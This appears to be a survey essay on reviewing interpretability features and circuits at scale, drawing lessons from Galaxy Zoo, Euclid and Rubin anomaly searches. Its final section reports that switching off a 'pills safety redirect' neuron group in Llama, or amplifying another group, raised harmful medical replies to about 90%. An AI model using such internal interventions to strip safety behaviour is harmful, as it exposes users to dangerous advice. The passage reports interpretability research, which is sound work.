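Human raters also cost more than SigLIP, the model that guides them. On the five-neuron test, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per description. Combining ratings with SigLIP's estimates worked best between about 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone worked best only above 1,000. At 0.4 cents each, 1,000 ratings cost $4, or $136 million for 34 million descriptions. Non-specialist raters may also favour simple descriptions over correct technical ones.

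### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, experts review a small number of features, and a classifier extends their judgements to the rest of the dictionary. For each feature, the tool shows 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity, and descriptions by three language models. It also shows each description's fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

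In the first of three stages, experts look for concepts that the autoencoder has divided arbitrarily between two features. The tool proposes pairs whose directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. One feature was active on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's description was accurate, so experts could find the fault only by comparing the two.

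In the second stage, experts decide whether the descriptions fit the activating examples. The tool rejects features with an average score below 0.35 without showing them to anyone. In the third stage, experts look for the cause of each failure. The descriptions may have missed a surface pattern, such as a shared word ending, or a context, such as a topic or tone. If the examples have nothing in common, the problem is the feature, and the expert marks it as noisy.

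At every stage, the tool recommends what to read next, in three phases:

1. It sorts the items into 20 groups (30 in the last stage) and shows the most typical member of each.
2. Once the classifier has learned from those labels, the tool shows the items about which it is least certain.
3. When the classifier's predictions have settled, two other classifiers check its confident answers, and the tool shows the items on which they disagree with it.

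The experts then set a confidence threshold above which the classifier labels items by itself. In the second and third stages, the classifier receives 11 numbers for each feature, which summarize the feature's scores and activity and how well the three descriptions agree. It doesn't receive the examples or the descriptions, so it can't distinguish between two kinds of failure that produce similar numbers.

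### How fast experts read

The three experts had one to three years' experience in interpretability. After a 30-minute tutorial, they worked for 127, 112 and 132 minutes and made 138, 167 and 168 judgements, respectively. They averaged 0.8 minutes per judgement. Comparing a pair of features took 0.5 to 0.8 minutes, checking descriptions took 0.8 to 0.9, and finding the cause of a failure took 0.8 to 1.1.

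These times come from people using a tool that had already gathered the examples, highlighted repeated phrases and grouped similar descriptions. The researchers worked more carefully when labelling 233 features for a reference set, which took about eight hours, or two minutes per feature. At that speed, reading a dictionary of 34 million features once would take about 580 person-years instead of 227. The experts earned $70 an hour, so each of their judgements cost about 91 cents, more than 150 times the price of a detection score.

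Each expert gave a final category by hand to 85 to 106 features. Together they covered 233, or 1.4% of the dictionary, and classifiers labelled the rest, so a few judgements could determine the labels of many features. One expert found two features whose descriptions had missed the context, and the classifier put 731 features in that category. For descriptions that had missed a surface pattern, the classifiers assigned 1,187 features based on another expert's six examples and 70 based on a colleague's three.

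### How good the labels were

*DECODE* measures quality with macro-F1. For one category, F1 combines reliability R and completeness C:

$$F_1 = \frac{2RC}{R+C}$$

A review with a reliability of 75% and a completeness of 60% has an F1 of 0.67. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fixed thresholds on the scores, no people | 0.36 |
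| One expert, hand and propagated labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert, hand labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, propagated labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

One of the paper's authors produced the reference labels with Claude Opus 4.8. The author and the model first labelled the features separately, without seeing the experts' answers. The author then read the model's reasons and decided the final labels. The figures therefore measure agreement with one person's reading of the categories, influenced by a language model.

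The reference set is also skewed towards hard features. It contains the 233 features that at least one expert labelled by hand, and the tool was designed to recommend ambiguous ones. The propagated labels may be more accurate on easier features, but the study has no random sample to test this. One expert suggested adding such a check to the tool. Reading 200 random features at 0.8 minutes each would take less than three hours.

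The score of 0.62 for three experts doesn't apply to the whole dictionary either. Every feature in the reference set had a hand label from at least one of the three, so combining their work replaced all the propagated labels in the test. This accounted for nearly all the improvement. Totalled across the three experts' separate results, replacing propagated labels with colleagues' hand labels produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting on features with several hand labels added nine. The test doesn't directly measure accuracy on the 16,151 features that nobody had labelled by hand.

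Methods with similar macro-F1 scores also made different mistakes. The fixed thresholds identified 84% of the well-described features but only 10% of the noisy ones, and labeled 58% of the noisy features as well described. The individual experts' propagated labels identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features. They were worse at identifying arbitrary splits, with completeness of 23% to 44%, compared with 77% for the thresholds. The experts' labels were much more useful than the automatic scores for a researcher who wants to remove meaningless features before using a dictionary.

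The experts' final labels marked 43% to 46% of the dictionary as noisy and 45% to 51% as well described. The experts also labeled many more noisy features than missed patterns by hand, so noise was probably the main fault among the features they read. The exact percentages are much less certain because they come almost entirely from the classifiers.

The experts agreed moderately well where their hand labels overlapped. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature noisy. The order of reading also mattered. One expert read the machine's descriptions before the examples and later reversed three verdicts. In one case, the descriptions mentioned "missing", and the expert at first overlooked phrases such as "citation omitted" that expressed the same idea.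 The two experts who started with the examples didn't have this problem.

### Where people and models agree

A language model could take over some of this judging if it reached the same verdicts as people. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) compared the two in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, using 723 candidate features for personality traits such as extraversion. The judges read answers that a model had written with a feature turned up or down by various amounts, rather than descriptions of the feature, and decided whether the trait changed clearly in one direction. Three psychologists judged the candidates separately and then discussed their disagreements. The language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking judged the same candidates.

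| | Model kept | Model rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists accepted | 103 | 35 | 138 |
| Psychologists rejected | 183 | 402 | 585 |
| Total | 286 | 437 | 723 |

The model kept 75% of the features that the psychologists kept (its completeness), but only 36% of the features it kept were ones they had also kept (its reliability). It kept twice as many features as they did, although its instructions were to reject any doubtful case. The model and the psychologists gave the same verdict on 70% of the features, but they would agree on 56% by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.31. Before their discussion, the psychologists' average agreement with one another was 0.74 on a similar measure.

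Using the model for triage would have cut the psychologists' reading by 60% but lost a quarter of the valid features. In the final procedure of Zhang and colleagues, one psychologist checks the model's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three. This procedure can recover the lost features only if the psychologist also checks the features the model rejected.

Models agree better with people on a narrower task, deciding whether a text fits a given description. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, studied models that send each token to a few of many small networks, and described which text each network receives. Two people and the language model GPT-5.6 Luna independently judged 150 texts, six for each of 25 networks. The two people agreed with each other on 81% of the texts (kappa 0.49), and the model agreed with people on 86% (kappa 0.60). The uncertainty in each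 kappa is about 0.15, so the test doesn't show that the model was the more consistent judge.

*C²R* (2026) reports even higher agreement on sparse autoencoder features. Three people recruited at a university each made 450 predictions about where 30 features of Gemma 2 2B would be active. GPT-5-mini's answers matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but the scores calculated from the two sets of answers had a correlation of only 0.74. Neither test shows that the descriptions are right, since people and models can agree that a text fits a wrong description.

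### Neuronpedia and the missing volunteers

The closest thing to Galaxy Zoo in interpretability was an early version of Neuronpedia. The site opened in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, and its creators made describing them a game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. A language model scored the players' descriptions, and the creators hoped to use the results to train better explainers. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* reports more than 10,000 submissions.

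The site then moved away from crowdsourcing and, as *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research* describes, towards hosting sparse autoencoders and tools for researchers. By August 2026, Neuronpedia (2026) offered more than five terabytes of activity records, descriptions and related data. The public can browse these, but language models now write most of the descriptions.

Most studies in which people judge language-model features directly have been small. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters divided 150 features among themselves and seven raters divided another 192, without knowing which autoencoder each feature came from. Each feature had only one rater, so the results can't show how often two people would agree.

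In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers wrote descriptions of features and rated how interpretable each one was from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 53 and neurons 33. The researchers warn that their workers were not a random sample of people, and that a random sample would probably have given more varied answers.

No published study appears to have repeated Galaxy Zoo's central test on language-model features, by having many untrained volunteers judge the same items and comparing the majority's answers with experts' answers. The crowd workers often described a feature by its topic, such as "text about politics", when it responded to a grammatical pattern such as plural nouns, so such a test should probably check for this mistake. One of the *DECODE* experts also found surface patterns easier to overlook than meaning.

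## Searching the sky for objects nobody expected

Soon after Galaxy Zoo opened in 2007, a Dutch primary-school teacher named Hanny van Arkel noticed a blue smudge beside one of the galaxies and pointed it out to the astronomers, who didn't know what it was. They named it Hanny's Voorwerp, from the Dutch word for "object", and later explained it as gas lit by a quasar, the bright surroundings of a black hole that is pulling in matter. Volunteers on the project's forum also collected small, round galaxies that looked green in the images. These Green Peas turned out to be a new class of compact galaxy that forms stars extremely fast. Raloff reports in *Citizen Astronomy* that volunteers also found possible gravitational lenses and a "blue banana" that the astronomers couldn't explain, all in the project's first year.

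The volunteers made these discoveries while doing another task. None of the site's six buttons fitted the Voorwerp, so vote counts alone would not have revealed it. A volunteer had to notice it and describe it to an astronomer. The discoveries also depended on people looking at every image, which they can't do in the newest surveys. Software has to choose which images people see, without examples of the unexpected objects they hope to find.

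### Unusual to a model, interesting to a person

In *Through the Citizen Scientists' Eyes*, Mantha, Roberts and colleagues (2024) tested how well a model can make that choice. They trained it on 250,000 random images from the Subaru telescope and used it to score 1.5 million images for how unusual they were. They then showed volunteers about 200,000 of the scored images in a project called Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful. This set included the top 1% by score, about 15,000 images, and a random sample of 185,000 from the rest.

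Volunteers saw 16 images at a time and clicked on any galaxies they found particularly interesting. About 2,000 people took part over two months, and at least ten looked at each image. They also discussed about 3,000 of the images on a forum and added tags such as "merger" or "gravitational lens".

The model's score measures how badly it redraws an image. Its generator turns a list of 128 numbers into a picture of a galaxy. Its discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones, and training against it makes the generator's pictures more realistic. Its encoder converts a real image into 128 numbers from which the generator can redraw it. Since the model learned mostly from common kinds of galaxy, it should redraw rare ones badly.

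The anomaly score combines two measures of the difference between the real image and the redrawn one:

$$S_{\text{anomaly}} = 0.8\,S_{\text{image}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{feature}}$$

The image score compares the two pictures pixel by pixel. The feature score compares the visual properties that the discriminator computes from them.

The anomaly score had no appreciable correlation with the share of volunteers who chose an image. Among images with similar image scores, volunteers more often chose those with high feature scores, but the relation was too weak to reliably predict their choices. Most of the images that more than half the volunteers chose had feature scores between about 1,000 and 2,000 and image scores between about 100 and 300.

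Part of the problem was image artefacts, such as coloured streaks, patches of noise and overexposed areas. These are rare and hard to redraw, so they can get very high image scores. Suppose an interesting galaxy has an image score of 200 and a feature score of 1,500, and an image with a streak has scores of 600 and 400. The galaxy's anomaly score is 460 and the streak's is 560, so the streak ranks higher. Experts checked random samples from one group of high-scoring images that volunteers had mostly ignored, and found that more than 95% were artefacts. The model was more useful for finding ordinary images, since many of the images that nobody chose had low scores.

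The random sample could also show how much a search of only the top 1% would miss. Each random image represents about eight in the full collection. If the top 1% contained 30 lenses and the random sample contained 20, there would be about 160 lenses outside the top 1%, and a search limited to the top 1% would find about 16% of all the lenses. These lens counts are invented, because Mantha and colleagues left full expert verification of the tagged images to later work.

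### One flag or a majority

Volunteers agreed more about mergers, in which two galaxies collide, than about gravitational lenses, which are rarer and have arcs that are easy to overlook. A typical image tagged as a merger attracted more clicks than one tagged as a lens, but lenses prompted longer discussions on the forum. One volunteer tagged six images as white dwarfs (the remains of burnt-out stars) or possible white dwarfs, and a volunteer later found one of them in an existing catalogue of known white dwarfs. Mantha and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't discard images that few people choose, because one person can be enough to recognize a lens.

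The effect of requiring more votes is easy to calculate. If each of n viewers independently flags an object with probability p, the chance that at least m of them do so is

$$P(\text{at least } m) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\,p^k\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If ten viewers each have a 10% chance of spotting a rare object, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance that a majority (six or more) flag it is about 0.015%, or one in 6,800. A majority rule would therefore miss almost every such object. It works much better for obvious ones. If each viewer has a 60% chance of flagging an image, a majority will flag it 63% of the time.

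Accepting single flags produces false alarms, because people also click on ordinary galaxies. In the table, 100 of the 200,000 images show a rare object, and each viewer has a 2% chance of flagging any given one of the others. The 100 and the 2% are invented.

| Flags required, out of ten viewers | Rare objects found, out of 100 | Ordinary images flagged | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 36,600 | 0.2% |
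| 2 | 26 | 3,200 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 170 | 4% |
| 6 (majority) | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | – |

If one flag were enough to send an image to an expert, the expert would have to look through 36,600 false alarms to find 65 rare objects. At Schawinski's speed of six seconds per image, this would take about 61 hours. Adding viewers would also add false alarms. With 29 viewers per image, the chance of finding a rare object would rise to 95%, but 44% of ordinary images would also get at least one flag.

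It helps to know which volunteers flagged an image. If 10% of volunteers flag a lens on average, each volunteer may have a 10% chance of recognizing one, or one volunteer in ten may always recognize them. In the second case, the project can try to identify the skilled volunteers. Mantha and colleagues took a small step toward this by giving double weight to 305 people who had made at least 100 classifications in the main Galaxy Zoo project. The weighting moved some rarer objects, including lenses, up the ranking. But if one experienced volunteer chooses an image and nine newcomers don't, the weighted share is 18%, still far below a majority.

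Earlier volunteer searches for lenses mixed in images with known answers to measure each volunteer's skill, then combined the votes using Bayes' rule, as Walmsley and colleagues describe in their paper on the Euclid telescope's lens search. Suppose a volunteer flags 80% of the known lenses and 2% of the other images. A flag from this person multiplies the odds that an image shows a lens by 0.80/0.02, or 40. If the odds start at 1 to 2,000, one such flag raises them to 1 to 50, and a second to 4 to 5. Flags from two skilled volunteers can be enough to justify an expert's attention, even if eight less skilled volunteers saw nothing.

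Another approach is to train a filter on the volunteers' choices and apply it to images that nobody has seen. Mantha and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which images more than half the viewers would choose. It would remove about 80% of a new collection. They report a reliability above 80% and a completeness of about 20%, but these two figures may be swapped. As published, they imply that a majority of viewers chose about 80% of the images. If the figures are swapped, the share would be 5%, which is more plausible.

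In either case, the filter finds popular images. The possible white dwarfs were unlike the images it selects, so it would probably discard them. It would also leave too much to read. Of the 20 billion galaxies in Rubin's main survey, 4 billion would remain after an 80% cut. (The paper gives 400 million, which would require a 98% cut.)

### Learning what one expert finds interesting

Software can also learn from an expert while the search is under way. Lochner and Bassett (2020), in *Astronomaly*, present a tool that first ranks objects by how unusual they are. An astronomer then rates some of the top objects from 0 to 5 for interest, and a second model predicts ratings for the rest. The tool combines the two into a new score:

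$$\hat S = S\,\tanh\!\big(\delta - 1 + \operatorname{arctanh}\tilde U\big)$$

$$\tilde U = 0.1 + 0.85\,\frac{U}{5} \qquad\qquad \delta = e^{\,d/d_0}$$

Here S is the original anomaly score and U is the actual or predicted rating. The distance d measures how much an object differs from the most similar one the astronomer has rated, and d₀ is the average of these distances.

A rated object has d = 0, so its new score is S multiplied by Ũ. A rating of 0 leaves it with 10% of its original score, and a rating of 5 leaves it with 95%. For an unrated object, the effect depends on distance. If the predicted rating is 0, an object at half the average distance keeps 63% of its score, and one at the average distance keeps 95%. The tool therefore lowers the ranking of objects that closely resemble rejected ones, such as more examples of the same artefact. Objects unlike anything the astronomer has rated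 stay near their original rank, so the astronomer still has a chance to see them.

In tests on Galaxy Zoo images and simulated data, the ratings roughly doubled the number of interesting objects among the first 100 that the user viewed. But the ratings can't make up for information that the software never measured. For the Galaxy Zoo test, Lochner and Bassett measured shape but not colour, and they point out that this version would not detect the Green Peas, which stand out mainly by their colour. They recommend combining several kinds of measurement, but warn that no method can guarantee a complete search.

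O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, took a related approach on a much larger scale. They used a neural network called AnomalyMatch to search small images cut from the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. They wanted to find edge-on discs of dust around young stars, and started with only three examples.

The network also learns from images without labels. It classifies a slightly altered copy of an image. If its confidence is high, training pushes it to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. After each round, the researchers looked at the highest-ranked images, labelled more of them and trained the network again. Some of these images showed other unusual objects, which the researchers added to the search. The final training set had 1,025 ordinary images and 375 anomalies, including 178 mergers and 63 lenses.

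The trained network took two and a half days to score the 99.6 million images. The researchers kept the top 5,000, or one in 20,000. Many were repeats because the source catalogue had split large galaxies into several entries. Removing the repeats left 1,339, which O'Ryan classified by eye with the help of earlier publications. He found 629 mergers, 140 possible lenses, 35 "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail long streams of gas, and smaller numbers of other types. Another 43 fitted no category. He judged 163 to be ordinary, so about 88% of the 1,339 counted as unusual.

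About 750 of the anomalies did not appear in earlier publications, according to the paper's breakdown, though its text gives 810. The search was meant to find dusty discs, but the only two in the final list were already known. O'Ryan and Gómez note that such discs are rare in images taken through the filter they used, and that some known ones were already in the training set.

The network could also find types of object missing from its training set. It gave high scores to lensed quasars before the researchers had labelled any. These are quasars whose light a galaxy has split into several bright points. The researchers then added one example to the training set and found more, all of them already known.

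The study does not report a miss rate, which an injection test could have measured. Nobody looked systematically below the top 5,000. The image processing was not designed to show faint structures, so some jellyfish galaxies may have been hard to see. Very large galaxies often filled the whole image, showed little detail and received low scores.

### Euclid's search for lenses

Searching for gravitational lenses poses much the same problem because they are so rare, even though astronomers know what they look like. Walmsley and colleagues expect about 100,000 among the 1.5 billion galaxies that Euclid will resolve, or one in 15,000. They plan to search the brightest 300 million. A model that classified 99.9% of ordinary galaxies correctly would still wrongly report about 300,000 of them as lenses. Even if it also found all 100,000 lenses, only a quarter of the galaxies it reported would be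 lenses.

The researchers therefore search in three steps, each slower and more careful than the last. Several neural networks first score the galaxies. Volunteers on the Space Warps website then look at the most promising ones, and experts grade those that the volunteers select. In an earlier project, Space Warps volunteers searched about 150,000 galaxies a month. At that pace, they would need two months to check 300,000 false reports. Experts typically inspect no more than 10,000 images in a whole search.

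The volunteers' step matters because software often produces poor candidates. In two earlier searches without volunteers, experts accepted about 3% of the software's candidates (46 of 1,480 and 89 of 3,500). One reason is that networks trained on simulated lenses can find simulated lenses very well but struggle with real images. The best network in the Euclid search was a version of Zoobot, which had already learned from real images.

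The search of the first Euclid data covered 63 square degrees, 0.45% of the planned surveys, and took about six weeks. It produced 497 lens candidates. The experts gave 250 of these the top grade, and 243 of those were new. The finds included rare arrangements, such as a galaxy that bends the light of two others at different distances. Walmsley and colleagues forecast about 7,000 good candidates from the next data release, scheduled for late 2026, and more than 100,000 from the full survey.

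A sequence of filters improves reliability but reduces completeness. If the networks keep 80% of the real lenses, the volunteers keep 80% of those and the experts keep 90% of what remains, the whole search finds only 58% of the real lenses. These percentages are invented, but the completeness of any search of this kind is the product of the fractions kept at each stage.

### Rubin's alerts

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory looks for things that change. Its software subtracts an older image of the same part of the sky from each new one and sends out an alert for every difference. An alert can mean that a star has exploded or changed in brightness, or that an asteroid has moved. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives the design limit as 10 million alerts a night. A person spending six seconds on each alert would need more than eight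 working years to look through one night's alerts.

The volumes reported from tests and the first public night were lower:

| Night | Alerts |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 July 2025, tests | 4 million each night |
| 19 February 2026, test | about 1 million |
| 20 February 2026, test | about 2 million |
| 24 February 2026, first public night | 800,000 |

In the July tests, the system sent each night's 4 million alerts in only one to two hours. Rubin Observatory expects the public stream to grow to as many as 7 million alerts a night.

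Some changes never produce an alert. From 12 July 2025 until the end of testing with the main camera, the system handled only 73% of the science images. It lost 22% because a copy of a database fell out of date, and most of the rest because the camera rotated unexpectedly. Findeisen and colleagues have since worked on both problems. These losses make every search that relies on the alerts less complete, however good its filters are.

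Astronomers receive the alerts through brokers, services that filter and classify them and compare them with existing catalogues. Seven brokers get the full stream, and two others get a selection from one of the seven. Rubin UK's *Lasair ingests 800,000 Rubin alerts as public alerts stream begins* (2026) reports that Lasair, a British broker and one of the seven, took in all 800,000 alerts from the first public night. Lasair lets astronomers write their own filters, while the Chilean broker ALeRCE specializes in rapid classification by machine learning.

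The volume of alerts also required new software. The *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (Kocevski, Margutti and colleagues, 2026) reports that an older system called Kowalski reached its limit at about a million alerts a night. Its successor, which runs the broker Babamul, uses a faster programming language and divides the work among many separate processes.

The two February tests show how few alerts lead to further observations. In *GOATS*, Soraisam, Avner and colleagues (2026) ran two filters on the broker ANTARES. Both filters accepted an alert only if the software rated the detection as very likely to be real, the source looked like a point, and the older image showed no light at that position. One filter selected sources active in the past 30 days, and the other selected sources that were turning bluer. Alerts that passed went to a chat channel, where the team read them as they arrived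 and chose targets bright enough for the available telescopes.

The team picked its first target within seven minutes of the alert and sent a request to one of the Gemini telescopes 14 minutes later. Over the two nights, it followed up 18 alerts from 16 objects, about one in every 170,000 alerts. It got spectra for seven of them. A spectrum separates an object's light by wavelength and is often needed to tell one kind of explosion from another. The first target was probably a Type Ic supernova, the explosion of a massive star that had lost its outer layers.

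The ratio overstates how much the team passed over, because many alerts concern known stars and asteroids, and the team ran the test to demonstrate the system rather than to follow up every good target. But the filters limited which unexpected objects the team could find. They required a source to look like a point, which would have excluded an extended glowing cloud like Hanny's Voorwerp.

Telescope time for spectra is now the scarcest resource. Kocevski and colleagues warn that there is already too little of it and that many promising events will go unclassified as alerts increase. Two planned space telescopes, UVEX and Lazuli, will help but won't provide enough time. Delays matter more here than in Galaxy Zoo, where an overlooked galaxy will look the same next year. A supernova fades within weeks or months, and its earliest stages may last only hours, so astronomers who find a missed alert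 later may have nothing left to observe.

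## Choosing which circuits and features people should read

A dictionary of features is long but fixed, whereas every new prompt produces another attribution graph. Nobody has a complete list of a model's circuits, the sets of connected features behind particular behaviours, so a team can't work through them all.

A graph also takes much longer to read than a feature. Many of its features do nearly the same job, so a researcher sorts them into groups called supernodes, names each one and follows the arrows between them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) puts this at one to two researcher-hours per graph. An expert could read 75 to 150 features in that time, at the 0.8 minutes per feature measured earlier. Annotating 1,000 graphs would take one person working full time six months to a year.

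Researchers have started to automate the grouping. They have also tried to reduce how much people have to read, either by having a model choose the graphs or by looking only at features that changed between two versions of a model.

### Grouping features by their descriptions

Patel and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to do the grouping and tested it on graphs of Google's Gemma 2 2B. GPT-5 mini first describes every feature in the pruned graph, using five examples that activate the feature and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses. Its instructions are to distinguish features that respond to a concept from features that promote it. For example, a feature active on the word "Texas" is labeled "Texas", but one that is active on "in" or "the" and promotes the names of capitals is labeled "say capital city".

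GPT-5 mini then sorts the features in three phases:

1. It reads the descriptions of the 50 most influential features and proposes groups, leaving out features that have little to do with the prompt.
2. It goes through the other features in batches of 50 and adds each one to an existing group, to no group or, rarely, to a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops irrelevant groups.

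In each phase, it also receives the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next tokens, which help it set how fine the groups should be. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the states around Texas can be grouped together, but Texas needs its own group.

Annotating a graph automatically costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585. At the $70 an hour that the *DECODE* experts earned, annotating a graph by hand would cost $70 to $140, more than a hundred times the automatic cost for the 585-feature graph.

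The researchers compared the pipeline with people on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. To adapt detection scoring to groups of features, they had a model describe each group from its members' descriptions. A judge model then uses this description in two tests. In the feature test, it reads ten feature descriptions and picks the one feature that belongs to the group. In the text test, it picks the five texts out of ten that activate the group's features.

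| Who or what formed the groups | Feature test | Text test | Features grouped per graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66.6% | 81.8% | 34 |
| Pipeline, 50 most influential features only | 80.8% | 81.7% | 27 |
| Pipeline, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 208 |
| Random grouping | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

The feature test probably exaggerates the pipeline's lead. The pipeline groups features by comparing their descriptions, and the test checks whether the descriptions match. People may group features for other reasons, such as their place in the graph. The test also uses features that the annotator left ungrouped as its nine wrong options. People grouped only 34 features per graph, so some of these options may belong to the group. People and the pipeline do about equally well on the text test, which depends less on the feature descriptions. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the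 judge, people were slightly ahead, at 72.0% to 70.9%.

Another test used questions for which researchers already understood the model's circuit. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model can first work out that the state is Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 such questions, half about US states and half about other countries. The pipeline produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, it left the relevant features ungrouped. In the third, the pruned graph contained no such feature, so the completeness score excludes that question and is 97 out of 99, or 98%.

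Switching off the intermediate group made the correct capital less probable, and doubling its activity made it more probable. The pipeline did worse on graphs of Gemma's neurons, grouping only 22% of them, compared with 60% of the features. For a question about Burlington, it found a Vermont group among the features but not among the neurons.

### Coherent groups that miss the mechanism

The capitals questions are an easy case because the hidden step is a named place. Addition has no such step. Earlier research found that language models add numbers by two routes at once, one that adds single digits exactly and another that estimates the size of the result. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems to test whether it would recover these routes.

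It produced 1,885 groups, and a judge model sorted them by name. About 65% were named for something visible in the problem, such as a digit or the plus sign, and another 29% for the output of a number. Only 12 groups, fewer than 1%, were named for an arithmetic mechanism. Some names had nothing to do with addition, such as "year digits" and "plus as 'at least'".

The groups still did well on the usual tests, scoring 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test across 20 of these graphs. Features for digits have similar descriptions, so a judge can easily see that they belong together, but grouping them doesn't show how the model gets the sum. A good score means that a group is coherent, but it supports the annotation as an explanation less strongly than it may seem to.

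Part of the failure comes from the pipeline's inputs. The pipeline ignores the arrows between features, and each feature's layer and position in the prompt. People use all of this information, and often trace a graph backwards from the output. The pipeline's instructions could also hide some circuits. One rule, meant to exclude commas and articles, forbids groups for grammatical patterns "under any circumstances", although another allows exceptions when the prompt is about grammar. One of the 15 reference prompts is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". The first rule could hide the relevant features from a reviewer interested in how the model tracks plural subjects.

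### A thousand graphs and ten readings

Patel and colleagues then used the pipeline to triage graphs that nobody had studied. They took 1,000 short Wikipedia passages that stop mid-sentence and traced how Gemma predicted the next word. They kept only passages where Gemma's first choice was correct and had a probability of at most 80%, and excluded words such as "the".

GPT-5.4 read each annotated graph's groups and some of its feature descriptions, then scored the graph from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

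- a hidden intermediate concept or several steps of reasoning
- several candidate answers or pathways active at once
- concepts more abstract than the words of the prompt
- a mechanism that a knowledgeable person would not expect
- any other interesting structure

The researchers used the scores to choose ten graphs to read, and found two of them interesting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", and Gemma predicted "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water. When the researchers let Gemma continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", so it may have been planning to mention a river. But "North Fork" is a common name for a branch of a river, and the features might reflect only that association. Switching off the features and checking whether Gemma still wrote about a river would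 help distinguish between these explanations.

The other prompt was about a film that won "the Academy Award for Best", and Gemma predicted "Animated". The graph had separate groups for animation, documentaries and other award categories, which suggests that the model was processing several possible answers in parallel.

Two out of ten is a reliability of 20%, though with so few graphs the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%. The missed rate is unknown because nobody read a sample of the other 990 graphs. The pipeline had already annotated them, so a check would have needed only reading time. Finding no interesting graphs in a random sample of 100 would still have left a lot of doubt. If 28 of the 990 were interesting, such a sample would have about a 5% chance of containing none, and the search would have found only two out of 30, a completeness of 7%.

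A random sample revealed how poorly the anomaly scores in Galaxy Zoo: Weird & Wonderful matched the volunteers' choices. GPT-5.4's scores for interest might do better, but we can't tell from the trial.

Mistakes in the annotation also affect the triage. The judge's instructions give the two routes for addition as an example of what should score highly, but those routes are almost never visible in the pipeline's groups, so the judge would have little reason to select a graph that contains them. The search also included only passages where Gemma's prediction was correct, which excluded graphs of the model's errors. A safety reviewer may most want to know why the model gets something wrong.

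### Grouping by cause and effect

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use some of the information that descriptions leave out. Their system groups neurons by what made them active and how they affected the output. For each neuron and prompt, it computes an attribution profile with two parts:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{output}_j = m \cdot \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

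m is the neuron's activity, x_i is the list of numbers that represents token i of the prompt, and y_j is the model's score for candidate next token j. Each derivative measures how much the quantity on top changes when the one below changes slightly. The first part estimates how much each token contributed to the neuron's activity, and the second part estimates how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each candidate token.

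Activating examples usually highlight the token on which a neuron is active, but the cause may be much earlier in the text. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B.

To compare two neurons, the system calculates how similar their input profiles are (a) and how similar their output profiles are (b). It sets negative values to zero and combines the two:

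$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", so a is 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it. Then b and s are both 0, and the system tends to put the neurons in different groups. It averages s over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose. With 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had opposite effects on every candidate answer, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

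Language models then describe what activates each group and what it promotes. For eight groups that people had formed by hand from the Dallas circuit, the model-written descriptions of inputs had about the same simulation scores as an expert's (0.77 and 0.78), and those of outputs scored higher (0.81 and 0.65). The model had an advantage in this comparison because the system wrote 20 descriptions of each group and kept the one with the highest score.

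The system also found the intermediate step in the Dallas question without human help. Llama normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. When the researchers switched off a group named "Dallas Texas", the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7% and that of "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.

They then studied a prompt about leftover pills that can lead Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The system traced about 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. With no neurons altered, 28% of the replies to the original prompt were harmful. Switching off the 13 neurons in a group named "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, although 21% of the replies were then incoherent. Doubling the activity of another group, which responds to the word "ridiculous", raised it to 90%.

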